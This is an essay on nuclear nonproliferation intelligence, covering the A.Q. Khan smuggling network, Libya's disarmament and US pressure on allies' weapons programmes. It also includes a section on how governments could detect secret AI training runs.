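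Robert Jervis argues in *Why Intelligence Fails* that hiding a programme is easier than finding one, and that analysts who know about a deception start to distrust true information as well. Iraq had lied to inspectors for years, so few Western officials believed it when it truthfully said it had no weapons of mass destruction. It had also been vague about whether it had them, to deter Iran.

Analysts also have few cases to learn from. By Bleek's count, only 31 countries have even explored a nuclear weapons programme, and an analyst may see only a handful in a career. That is too few to find out whether "high confidence" judgments are right nine times in ten. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) avoided this problem by having about 2,000 national security officials make many judgments each, and found them badly overconfident.

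A vivid recent failure can influence analysts more than the long record does. After missing India's 1974 nuclear test, Western agencies portrayed the country as keener to build an arsenal than it was. Cullen Nutt argues that agencies are quicker to see a weapons programme if they recently missed one, and demand much more proof if they recently raised a false alarm. Israel, embarrassed at having missed Libya's programme, was readier to suspect Syria of building a reactor than the CIA was after its false alarm over Iraq. Bakich (2019), in *Article Review 119*, finds Nutt's argument plausible but incomplete. American intelligence failed to foresee the attacks of September 2001, yet its analysts remained sceptical afterwards about claims that Iraq was working with al-Qaeda.

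Arithmetic would cause trouble even for unbiased analysts. Suppose that 180 countries have no nuclear weapons and that two of them are secretly building one. A warning sign, such as a suspicious pattern of purchases, appears in 90 per cent of the guilty countries and only 10 per cent of the innocent ones. On average it will correctly pick out 1.8 countries (2 × 0.9) and wrongly pick out 17.8 (178 × 0.1). By Bayes' rule, the chance that a country showing the sign is guilty is 1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 17.8), or about 9 per cent. Waiting for more signs of the same quality changes the odds:

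| Independent signs required | Guilty countries flagged | Innocent countries flagged | Chance that a flagged country is guilty | Chance of missing a guilty country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 17.8 | 9% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.62 | 1.78 | 48% | 19% |
| 3 | 1.46 | 0.18 | 89% | 27% |

An agency that requires three signs will raise few false alarms but miss more than a quarter of real programmes. It can reduce one error by accepting more of the other, which is roughly what agencies do after each failure. Only better evidence can reduce both. The signs also have to be independent. In 2002 several reports about Iraq's mobile germ factories seemed to support each other, but most of them came from a single source, known as Curveball.

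Inspections provide good independent evidence, and Bollfrass found that estimates were usually more accurate where inspections were stricter. Sharing information inside a government would help too. After US intelligence failed to predict India's 1974 nuclear test, an American review found that each group of collectors had assumed "the other guy" was responsible for getting hard evidence about India's plans.

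### Looking for a hidden AI training run

No treaty limits the training of AI models, but several researchers have asked how governments could enforce one. The largest projects would be hard to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. A site that size needs big power lines and cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. A government could avoid the grid by using its own generators, since some aircraft carriers have reactors large enough to supply such a site, but it would still have to get rid of the heat.

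Chip purchases are another clue. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes collecting several years of sales records from chipmakers and distributors, because even a secret state project has probably bought its chips through traceable channels. But such records can be incomplete, as the smuggling of Nvidia's chips to China shows. Even by Epoch AI's low estimate, enough chips were smuggled to fill two or three sites of 100,000 chips each. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that records of other specialised parts might help fill the gaps.

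After finding a data centre, inspectors still have to work out what it is being used for. When a large model is being trained, thousands of chips usually calculate together, pause to exchange results and start again, so their power use rises and falls in step. Power use is less regular when the chips are answering customers' questions. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) modelled the readings of a power meter outside the operator's control, and concluded that the meter could detect this kind of training and that hiding the pattern would be expensive. The result comes from a simulation, and inspectors would need permission to install the meter.

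Earlier experiments used sensors much closer to the chips. One used a probe clamped to the chips' power cables and distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy. Another used readings from the chips themselves and reached 98.2 per cent, but its accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest cases when the operator disguised the work.

Even 97 per cent accuracy would leave inspectors with many false alarms. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that use more than 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount. If there were 1,000 such centres, one of them was hiding a forbidden training run, and a sensor wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the others, inspectors would have about 30 innocent sites to rule out. They could manage that many visits if the owners let them in. Some of the 30 might be training models legally, and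 inspectors could not distinguish that from illegal training with a power meter.

Smaller projects are much harder to find. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, the 2,048 chips on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model would draw less than 3 megawatts. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres use more than 0.1 megawatts, and large hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses can look similar from outside. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that power use does not help identify the smallest of these data centres. A developer could also spread the training over several small sites, though the chips would then be harder to coordinate.

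Improvements in algorithms, the methods by which models learn, may leave almost no trace. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. An ordinary office could supply the 10 kilowatts or so that those chips need, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster. Scher's best hope for detection is that many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large models, so a serious project would eventually need a bigger and more visible test.

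Intelligence services can also watch the researchers themselves. Scher estimates that the most important ones number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for the services to notice some of them changing jobs or disappearing from conferences. In 1942 Flyorov guessed that the Americans had a bomb project because their physicists had stopped publishing, but a lack of publications is a weaker clue in AI, where companies already keep much of their research private. Scher puts whistleblowers at the top of his list of ways to find covert projects, and suggests offering them rewards and asylum for their families. It took defectors to explain Biopreparat. This approach would work less well as AI systems take over more of the research, because a largely automated laboratory would employ far fewer people who could defect.

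## Breaking up the A.Q. Khan smuggling network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist behind Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant, led the smuggling network that supplied Iran with second-hand centrifuge parts from Pakistan. American and British intelligence services watched the network closely for about three years before breaking it up in 2003 and 2004. Officials who worked on the case still disagree about whether the services waited too long.

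### From Amsterdam to Pakistan

In May 1972 Khan joined an engineering firm in Amsterdam that worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium developing centrifuges for civilian nuclear fuel. He was supposed to see only the less sensitive papers, but over three and a half years he got into top-secret files on every stage of enrichment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* (2005). Frits Veerman, a photographer at the firm, noticed sensitive documents in Khan's home and reported him, but nobody acted on the warning, and Veerman lost his job.

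Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975, supposedly on holiday, and sent his resignation by post. According to the Arms Control Association, he had stolen centrifuge designs and a list of about 100 suppliers. The list may have been as valuable as the designs, because Pakistan could not make most of the parts. From 1976 Khan bought them through Pakistani embassies and front companies, often from Urenco's subcontractors. He later boasted that suppliers had "begged us to purchase their goods". By the mid-1980s Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon.

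Khan then moved to a better centrifuge, the P-2, whose steel rotor spins faster than the aluminium rotor of the older P-1. That left him with spare P-1 parts, which he began exporting through many of the channels he had used for imports, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). Iran became his first major customer in 1987. In late 1990 he offered centrifuges and a bomb design to Iraq, but Iraqi officials suspected a sting and asked for a sample first. Egypt and Syria apparently turned him down too. North Korea got centrifuge designs, a few sample machines and lists of suppliers, apparently in exchange for help with missiles.

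### How the supply chain worked

Libya was the most ambitious customer. Khan first offered its officials centrifuge technology in January 1984, but they decided the work was beyond them. They bought some P-1 designs and components in 1991 but felt they had overpaid, and a UN embargo the next year left much of their order in a Dubai warehouse. Iranian scientists later received some of it, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008). In 1997 Khan agreed to sell Libya a complete bomb-making factory for about $100 million.

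The centrepiece was an order for 10,000 P-2 centrifuges. Each has about 100 different components, so the network had to supply roughly a million parts. Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, explain that it divided the work among ordinary workshops, some of whose owners seem not to have known what they were making:

| Place | Part in the Libyan order |
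|---|---|
| Pakistan | Designs and know-how |
| Malaysia | Stationary aluminium parts, about 15 per cent of all components |
| Turkey | Motors, power supplies and magnets |
| South Africa | Equipment for feeding uranium gas in and drawing it out |
| Spain and Italy | Machine tools for a workshop in Libya |
| Dubai | Repacking, new paperwork and payments |

A workshop would import its metal or machinery, make the part and send it to Dubai with a false statement about who would use it. Brokers there repacked it for Libya. The Malaysian factory got aluminium from Europe and Russia by way of Singapore, as the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010) documents. Inspectors traced Libya's equipment to companies and individuals in 13 countries. A licensing officer in any of those countries would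 have seen a harmless-looking order for tubes or pumps.

B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, coordinated production and handled much of the money. He told Malaysian police that Iran had paid about $3 million in cash, delivered in two briefcases, for two containers of used centrifuges. Fox News' *The A.Q. Khan Report by Pakistan ISI*, a text presented as a Pakistani intelligence report, describes another $5 million from Iran, part of which went into an account under an invented name.

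The network's one serious technical weakness was in making rotors. The South African workshop tried to make the P-2's steel rotors and failed, and Libya never received any rotating parts for its large order. Albright and Hinderstein thought that Libya could have finished the plant in four or five years and then made enough uranium for about ten bombs a year. Their estimate looks optimistic, since Libya still needed 10,000 rotors that nobody had made, and by April 2002 it had not finished a single cascade of the simpler P-1 machines.

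### Early chances to stop Khan

According to Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005), former Dutch prime minister Ruud Lubbers said on Dutch radio in August 2005 that the Netherlands had held off acting against Khan in 1975 and again in 1986 because the CIA wanted to learn more about him. If he was right, the CIA's timing was very bad, because in 1975 Khan had not yet moved to Pakistan and in 1986 he had not yet made his first known sale to Iran.

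The evidence for the claim is thin. Lubbers had been economics minister in 1975, so he was in a position to know, but he was recalling events of up to 30 years earlier. The State Department declined to discuss it, according to Dawn's *US plays down A.Q. Khan report*. In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison over two letters asking for classified information. An appeal court quashed the verdict because he had never received a proper summons. Dawn reported that the judge in the first trial later asked for the case files, learned that they had vanished from the archive, and found this easier to understand after hearing Lubbers. The missing files are suspicious, but they do not show that the CIA asked for anything.

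American officials knew about Khan's purchases by 1979, but for most of the next decade they tolerated Pakistan's programme because they needed the country's help in Afghanistan. They were slower to notice his sales. The CIA received reports in 1989 that Khan was supplying Iran, but Robert Einhorn, a senior State Department official at the time, told the Los Angeles Times that he and his colleagues thought Khan travelled mainly to buy. They also believed that Iran had turned to Russia instead. Khan remained Iran's main nuclear supplier for at least a decade, and during those years the agencies misunderstood much of what they saw.

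### Inside the network

The agencies got their chance when Khan moved production out of Pakistan, where they had found it very hard to recruit sources or plant listening devices. By April 2000 they knew he was supplying enrichment equipment to a Middle Eastern customer, probably Libya. In March 2002 British analysts described a business based in Dubai with its own factory in Malaysia.

Some of the best information came from the Tinners, a Swiss family of engineers. Friedrich Tinner had worked with Khan since the mid-1970s, and his son Urs supervised production at the Malaysian factory. Dawn's *Swiss family used to thwart N-supplies, says NYT* summarises a New York Times account in which the CIA recruited Urs in 2000 and he brought in his father and his brother Marco. The Institute for Science and International Security (2008) thinks that the CIA pressed the family into service later, most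 likely in 2003, and that the Tinners apparently hid that they had nuclear weapon designs. The later date would make them less important to the operation. In either case, the CIA was relying on people who were still in the smuggling business and had reasons to withhold information.

In August 2003, workers in Malaysia loaded five containers of centrifuge parts onto a ship. Satellites tracked the cargo to Dubai, where somebody relabelled it "used machinery" and transferred it to the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship bound for Libya (OODA Loop (2004)). After the *BBC China* passed through the Suez Canal, the United States arranged with the German and Italian governments to divert it to Taranto in southern Italy, where officials removed the containers in early October.

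The seizure would alert Khan, so the Americans had approached Pakistan first. On 25 September the CIA's director, George Tenet, met President Pervez Musharraf in a New York hotel and showed him Pakistani centrifuge drawings that the agency had taken from Khan. Tobey (2017) explains in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* that Khan was a national hero whom even Musharraf was wary of crossing, so Tenet presented the matter as treason, which was a stronger charge in Pakistan than proliferation. Musharraf still took more than four months to act. Khan confessed on television on 4 February 2004 and said he had acted without the government's approval. He was pardoned but placed under house arrest. Many specialists doubt that he could have shipped centrifuges for years without the army's help. Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him in person.

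The Tinner case shows how a covert operation can spoil a prosecution. Swiss police had seized the family's files, including bomb designs, and in November 2007 the Swiss government ordered them all destroyed. The United States had suggested handing the designs to a nuclear-armed state, which would have let Swiss prosecutors keep using them. In *Fall Tinner* (2009), the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight body, the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, found that the cabinet had never considered this offer and that destroying everything was disproportionate. The Tinners eventually agreed to plead guilty to smuggling, but Leonard Weiss notes in a review of a book on the network that the vast majority of Khan's associates escaped serious punishment.

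### Why Libya gave up its weapons

Libya had begun secret talks before the seizure. In March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began, Muammar Gaddafi's son Saif and his intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, told MI6 that they wanted to "clear the air" about banned weapons. Stephen Kappes of the CIA and a British colleague met the Libyans several times over the next six months, and Gaddafi met Kappes in September. But the Libyans would not agree to proper inspections or admit what they had.

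After the seizure the Libyans moved quickly. On 7 October a British officer told them about the *BBC China*, and American and British experts were in Libya by the 19th. The Libyans gave only partial answers during the first visit. During the second, in December, they admitted that Libya had a nuclear weapons programme and a stock of chemical weapons. Libya publicly renounced both on 19 December.

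American officials gave the seizure most of the credit for Libya's decision to give up its nuclear weapons program. Ploughshares' *How We Dodged Libya's Nuclear Bullet* argues instead that after years of American and UN sanctions, Gaddafi needed Western markets more than he needed the weapons. Ray Takeyh, a specialist on the Middle East, credits containment, sanctions and diplomacy, and rejects the idea that the Iraq war caused the decision. The war's effect is hard to separate from that of the other pressures on Libya. *From the Shores of Tripoli* suggests that the war pushed Gaddafi into the talks, but that he lost interest once American forces got bogged down in Iraq, which nearly ended the talks.

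Libya had been seeking better relations since the late 1990s and sent Washington many messages from 2002, according to SIPRI's *Libya's renunciation of NBC weapons and missiles*. Sanctions can explain this, but the war and the seizure cannot, because they came later. But sanctions had not persuaded Gaddafi to stop buying centrifuges, and he may have hoped to get them lifted while keeping some of his programme. The seizure made that much harder, because he now knew that foreign agencies could see his purchases. Patient talks then gave him a way to give up the programme. Saif later said that the quiet handling of the seizure had convinced his father that the Americans did not want to humiliate him.

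Libya declared or surrendered a great deal:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Nuclear equipment of all kinds | About 500 tons |
| P-1 centrifuges | 20 assembled, and parts for 200 more |
| P-2 centrifuges | 2, and non-rotating parts for thousands |
| Uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich | About 2 tonnes |
| High-strength steel for rotors | 38 tons |
| Warhead documents | About 100 drawings and hundreds of pages of notes |
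| Bulk chemical agents | More than 25 tons |
| Empty chemical munitions | More than 3,000 |

An American transport plane and later a ship took the most important nuclear items out of Libya. The warhead papers, which the Libyans handed over in two plastic shopping bags, described a bomb that China had tested in 1966 and later shared with Pakistan. The IAEA found no sign that Libya had worked on a weapon, and judged that it could not make the components. After rebels overthrew Gaddafi in 2011, however, the new government found several hundred shells filled with mustard agent that he had never declared.

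### Watching or acting

An intelligence agency that finds a smuggling network can shut down the part it knows about or keep watching. Closing one workshop warns the people running the others, who may move and change their methods. Waiting may reveal the remaining suppliers and customers, but deliveries continue in the meantime. Waiting makes sense only while the extra information outweighs the harm from the next few deliveries.

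Einhorn said that the United States could have stopped the network "as we knew it" at any time, but that the argument for waiting until it could eliminate the whole network had prevailed. John Wolf, another State Department official, called the result "a textbook case of government doing things right". The operation ended a weapons programme without a war and exposed suppliers on several continents.

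George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment could not see what the agencies had gained by waiting, given what Iran and North Korea had received. The delay is hardest to defend in the case of Libya. Khan's network delivered the warhead designs there in late 2001 or early 2002, at least 18 months after the agencies had concluded that he was running a smuggling ring and named Libya as a suspected customer. In the summer of 2002 members of the network realised that someone was watching them and began shredding papers and deleting emails, so further waiting meant losing some evidence while gathering more.

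The agencies could wait to seize centrifuge parts because the parts are bulky and Libya needed a million of them. Seizing a shipment in 2003 was nearly as useful as seizing one in 2001. But the owner of a design can copy it before anyone takes it back. The IAEA found that much of the network's information, including some on weapon design, was in electronic form. Agencies therefore have reason to act sooner against a network that may be selling designs, but they do not always know what a network is selling. Wolf was unsure whether the Americans or British had known about Libya's warhead plans before Libya decided to disarm.

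The agencies also delayed for reasons that had little to do with how best to dismantle the network. The NSA feared exposing expensive ways of listening to Khan, and after September 2001 Washington needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda. Waiting from 2000 until some point in 2002 still seems defensible, because the agencies were still learning how the network was organised. They failed for longer in the 1990s, when Iran and North Korea did much of their buying.

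### What the buyers kept

Libya lost its enrichment equipment but kept 2,263 tonnes of IAEA-checked uranium ore concentrate, which is useless for a bomb without enrichment. Iran kept its machines, drawings and trained engineers. The roughly 500 P-1 centrifuges it bought in the mid-1990s could have made only about a quarter of a bomb's worth of uranium a year, so the ability to build others was far more important than the machines themselves. Albright and Hinderstein doubted that Iran could have developed centrifuges without the network. Inspectors also found an Iranian document on shaping uranium metal, a step in making a bomb.

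North Korea surrendered nothing it had received from the network. In 2010 it showed American visitors a centrifuge plant, after earlier denying that it had any such programme. Nobody outside Pakistan knows exactly how much of the plant came from Khan. Pakistan also kept its nuclear weapons, and by 2005 European investigators thought that parts of the old network were buying for Pakistan again.

### New rules for stopping ships

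In May 2003 President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which countries promise to use their existing laws to stop shipments related to weapons of mass destruction. Five months earlier, the United States had been embarrassed when it had to release North Korean missiles found on their way to Yemen. The initiative creates no new right to board ships, but members agree in advance whom to call and who can authorise a search, and they practise together, so that a cargo is less likely to reach port while diplomats are still negotiating.

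In 2004 Condoleezza Rice, then Bush's national security adviser, cited the seizure of the *BBC China* as proof that the Proliferation Security Initiative worked. Tenet wrote that catching the ship had "almost nothing to do with that program". Kappes disagreed, saying the initiative was the reason they could bring the ship into port. Tobey reasonably concludes that the seizure would almost certainly have happened anyway but was easier because Germany and Italy had already joined. In 2005 Rice, by then secretary of state, said that members had cooperated on 11 successful efforts in nine months, but she gave few details. Nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing how many shipments got through.

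UN Security Council resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, addressed the weak laws that Khan had exploited. It requires every country to secure weapons-related materials, make it a crime for private groups to spread such weapons, and enforce export controls, which had barely existed in several places where Khan's workshops and brokers operated. The United Arab Emirates passed an export-control law in 2007, and Malaysia passed one in 2010. Had such laws existed earlier, officials in Dubai and Kuala Lumpur would have had firmer grounds to stop Tahir's shipments. Washington had also been pressing both governments directly, so the resolution was probably only part of the reason they passed these laws.

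## Pressing and paying governments to give programmes up

The United States could offer to lift sanctions on Libya, but it had little aid or protection to take away. It had far more influence over its allies, which relied on it for troops, weapons, loans and reactor fuel. When American agencies found an ally working towards a bomb, Washington could privately threaten to withdraw this support, then send inspectors to check that the work had stopped. It did this to South Korea in the mid-1970s and to Taiwan for more than a decade.

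### South Korea and the French plant

In early 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops from South Korea. The country's military ruler, Park Chung-hee, began to doubt that the Americans would defend him against North Korea. In December 1974 he approved work on a nuclear warhead under a secret programme called Project 890. His government was also negotiating with France for a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel.

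American officials soon noticed South Korea's interest in nuclear weapons. In July 1974 the embassy in Seoul reported a "visceral feeling" that most senior defence planners wanted to be able to make them. By November the secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, had a report that Park had told Korean journalists he wanted atomic bombs by 1977. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) includes these documents. A French diplomat confirmed the talks about the plant, and in January 1975 American intelligence agencies concluded that South Korea could have nuclear weapons and missiles to carry them within ten years.

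Washington first approached the suppliers. Canada was selling South Korea a power reactor and used the sale to press Park's government to ratify the NPT, which it did in April 1975. A French official said there wasn't much money in reprocessing plants and that France would not object if South Korea cancelled, provided somebody compensated the French manufacturer. An American threat would have been much weaker if France had insisted on the sale.

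The South Koreans refused at first. In September 1975 the acting foreign minister told the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, that the plant was for research and that Japan was doing the same. Sneider replied, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea’s First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023), that Japan "was not on the DMZ", the fortified strip between the two Koreas. The next month South Korea's ambassador in Washington argued that the plant was too small to make bomb material. An American official answered, in a point the ambassador called "devastating", that it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of continuous running, enough for about three bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki.

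The most immediate threat concerned electricity. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council* described a plan to warn Seoul that it could lose American nuclear assistance, including a loan for its second American-built power reactor. Congressional committees had already told the administration that they were unlikely to approve the loan unless South Korea cancelled its planned reprocessing plant, according to a document published by the National Security Archive. American diplomats could therefore present the threat as a forecast of what Congress would do, which made it more believable and left the South Koreans less room to bargain.

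In December 1975 Seoul asked what nuclear help it would get if it cancelled. Washington said it would send experts to discuss cooperation once South Korea had cancelled. Park's government ended its talks with France in January 1976, and Kissinger agreed with his Canadian counterpart that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow", as History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* reports. Park suspended all of Project 890 in December 1976.

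American pressure was not the only reason South Korea gave up its nuclear weapons programme. *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011) uses a 1978 CIA report to show that the programme was in poor shape. About fifty people were working on the warhead, but they squabbled, lacked the necessary skills and made little progress. The American reaction after North Korean soldiers killed two American officers at the border in August 1976 also reassured Park. The United States sent warships and flew B-52 bombers every day, close enough to appear on North Korean radar.

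The halt was incomplete. In January 1977 President Jimmy Carter ordered an American division and the nuclear weapons kept in South Korea to be withdrawn, and that September Park restarted the missile work. In 1978 the CIA found no sign that he had restarted work on a warhead or reprocessing. But in 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had separated a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched a little uranium in 2000 without telling the IAEA. The amounts were far too small for a bomb, but inspectors had missed the plutonium for two decades.

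### Taiwan's promises

Taiwan depended on the United States even more than South Korea did, but took much longer to give up its nuclear weapons programme. It had a Canadian research reactor like the one that made the plutonium for India's 1974 test, and in 1972 the CIA estimated that the reactor could produce enough plutonium for two bombs a year. Washington was then trying to build a relationship with China, which might have reacted violently to a Taiwanese bomb.

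Burr (2007), in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*, documents a series of confrontations that followed much the same pattern each time:

| Year | What American officials found | What Taiwan promised |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Talks with Belgian and French companies about a reprocessing plant | To drop the plant |
| 1976 | A secret effort to acquire reprocessing technology | To do nothing related to reprocessing |
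| 1977 | Suspicious work at the Institute for Nuclear Energy Research | To redirect the institute towards nuclear power |
| 1978 | Signs of a secret uranium enrichment programme | Not to develop any nuclear device |
| 1988 | A shielded room for handling used reactor fuel | To dismantle it and shut down the research reactor |

After the first promise, an American diplomat in Taipei warned that someone might still push Taiwan towards weapons work. He was right, so Washington began to demand access as well as promises. American experts inspected the institute repeatedly from 1977. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*, the United States also made Taiwan dismantle its plutonium facilities and return plutonium that America had supplied, and sought permission to remove the reactor's used fuel. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo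 complained that Washington treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

Despite the inspections, some of Taiwan's scientists and officers still wanted a nuclear weapon. The BBC's *The man who helped prevent a nuclear crisis* recounts how the CIA recruited Chang Hsien-yi, an army colonel and the institute's deputy director, in the early 1980s. He could tell the agency what the institute was doing between inspections. Chang has said he feared that "politically ambitious" people would use his research in ways that harmed Taiwan.

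In January 1988 the CIA got him out. It supplied a new passport and arranged for an American company to give him a work visa, and he flew to Seattle via Hong Kong while his wife travelled through Japan, according to Taipei Times' *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China*. American officials then visited the institute and found the shielded room. Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium there, but building the room broke its earlier promises. Chiang had died that month, and the Reagan administration insisted that his successor, Lee Teng-hui, sign another pledge. By March Taiwan had stopped work on the plant and shut down the reactor, Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported.

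A former member of Lee's national security team still regards Chang's defection as a betrayal that deprived Taiwan of a deterrent against China (Taipei Times (2017)). Chang's information was evidently valuable, because eleven years of American visits had not discouraged the institute from trying again. But the earlier pressure had also helped, by removing much of the equipment and plutonium that Taiwan would otherwise have had when it resumed the work.

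### Why sanctions look weaker than they are

Success with two highly dependent allies doesn't show that pressure usually works. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller examined how well sanctions work against nuclear programmes. He analysed countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, compiled a list of American sanctions over nuclear programmes, and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail.

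Sanctions have usually failed once a programme is under way. They succeeded in only 3 of 22 cases (14 per cent), according to *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of Miller's later book on the subject. The failures include sanctions against South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. Miller's explanation is that governments with the most to lose from sanctions usually avoid starting a programme, so those that do start one tend to be the ones that sanctions hurt least.

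Suppose that 20 governments would like a bomb. Fourteen of them depend heavily on American trade, aid or troops, and six do not. The United States credibly threatens to punish anyone who starts a programme:

| | Never start | Start, then stop under sanctions | Start and continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 dependent governments | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 other governments | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Suppose 20 governments consider starting a programme, and the threat of American sanctions deters 12 of them. The United States imposes sanctions on the eight that start, and only two of those stop. Sanctions therefore appear to work 25 per cent of the time (2 ÷ 8), but the policy has stopped 14 of the 20 governments, or 70 per cent. A list of sanctions imposed leaves out the 12 governments that were deterred by the threat.

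Nobody can directly count the governments that were deterred, so Nicholas Miller of Brown University looked at whether dependence on the United States made more difference after the threat to cut off aid became credible. Congress passed laws in 1976 and 1977 that cut off aid to countries trading in enrichment or reprocessing technology without adequate safeguards. Miller found that countries that depended on the United States were then less likely than others to pursue a bomb, whether or not he allowed for membership of the NPT. According to Miller, nearly a dozen states started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

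South Korea and Taiwan fit this theory fairly well. Both started their programmes before the laws existed and could reasonably have expected Washington to be more tolerant. When it turned out not to be, they had a strong reason to change course. Governments that start a programme today should already expect sanctions, so they learn little new when sanctions are imposed.

Miller's argument is persuasive, but his figures probably overstate the effect of sanctions, because other policies also contributed. The Nuclear Suppliers Group was making reactors and reprocessing plants harder to buy at about the same time. The Soviet Union was also restraining its own allies, as Andrew Coe notes in the roundtable. Coe doubts Miller's claim that rewards work less well than threats. France and Pakistan expected American help whatever they did, so offering it gave them no reason to stop.

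A threat also needs a believable promise that a government can avoid punishment by complying, which CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) says people often overlook. The government also has to expect that cheating will be noticed. Matthew Fuhrmann, another contributor to the roundtable, compares this to speeding, where drivers slow down if they expect to be caught and heavily fined. Intelligence agencies may therefore deter some programmes just by being known for finding them.

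### Threatening to abandon an ally

Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that American protection often does not reassure allies enough to prevent proliferation, because an ally can never be certain that the protection will last. The protector may also have to threaten to leave unless the ally gives up its nuclear plans, and promise to stay if it does. Gerzhoy expects this to work best on allies that cannot defend themselves alone.

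Gerzhoy tested the theory on American policy towards West Germany from 1954 to 1969, using government documents and earlier histories. West Germany hosted hundreds of thousands of American troops and had a treaty guarantee and access to American nuclear weapons under NATO arrangements, but its leaders still wanted nuclear weapons of their own. He found that they gave up this ambition only after the United States combined threats to its military commitment with assurances that it would keep the commitment if they complied.

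Gerzhoy counts 27 countries under American protection during the Cold War, 12 of which still explored or pursued nuclear weapons. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, finds Gerzhoy's account of West Germany convincing but asks how much reassurance an ally needs. Troops and consultation apparently did not reassure West Germany enough, since its interest in nuclear weapons revived when President Lyndon Johnson dropped a plan for a jointly controlled NATO nuclear force. One detailed case also can't show how often threatening an alliance works. But South Korea looks similar, because Park stopped his nuclear weapons programme after the United States had both threatened the alliance and shown that it would fight for South Korea.

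An ally that takes a threat to leave seriously has even more reason to want a bomb, at least until it receives a convincing promise of protection. Carter created this problem by planning to withdraw from South Korea without asking Park for anything in return.

### Israel's reactor

Pressure can fail because the government applying it decides that something else matters more. France helped Israel build a reactor near Dimona in the Negev desert from the late 1950s. American spy planes photographed the site in 1958, but the US government did not recognise it as a reactor until 1960. Israeli officials variously described it as a textile factory and a research centre.

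In July 1963 President Kennedy warned Israel's new prime minister, Levi Eshkol, that American support "could be seriously jeopardized" if the United States could not get reliable information about Israel's nuclear reactor. Eshkol agreed to let American scientists visit, and they went about once a year from 1964 to 1969. The Israelis controlled the tours and kept them short, and the visitors never found the underground plant where Israel separated plutonium. Israel probably assembled its first crude bombs in 1967.

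By 1968 the CIA believed that Israel had nuclear weapons or could quickly make them. That autumn Paul Warnke, a Pentagon official, tried to make the sale of 50 Phantom fighter jets conditional on Israeli nuclear restraint. President Johnson decided to sell them without that condition. In July 1969 Kissinger told President Nixon that withholding the jets would be the most effective way to pressure Israel, but warned that it would cause enormous political trouble at home.

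That September Nixon met Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir. They apparently agreed that the United States would tolerate the weapons if Israel neither tested nor announced them, though neither government has published a full record of the conversation. The American visits to Dimona then ended. Bell (2023) lists deals to keep the Israeli and Pakistani arsenals opaque among American non-proliferation successes. Israel's silence may have made it easier for Egypt and other neighbours to do without a bomb, but the outcome was a much smaller success than Kennedy had wanted.

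### Pakistan during the Afghan war

Pakistan was the first hard test of the laws that Miller thinks made American threats credible. The Carter administration cut off most aid in April 1979, after learning that Khan was building an enrichment plant. Eight months later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed to send weapons through Pakistan to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 Congress let President Reagan waive the 1976 law. His administration offered Pakistan $3.2 billion over six years and agreed to sell it 40 F-16 fighters.

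In 1985 Congress adopted the Pressler amendment, which required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush certified this through 1989. Officials could defend the certifications by saying that Pakistan had not assembled a bomb, even if it had made the parts. This was a very generous reading of the law, since assembly might have taken only days.

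In July 1987 customs agents in Philadelphia arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani-born Canadian who was trying to buy a special steel used in centrifuges. Another law required the president to end aid to a country that smuggled nuclear goods from the United States. Reagan concluded in January 1988 that Pakistan had broken it, but waived the penalty on national security grounds.

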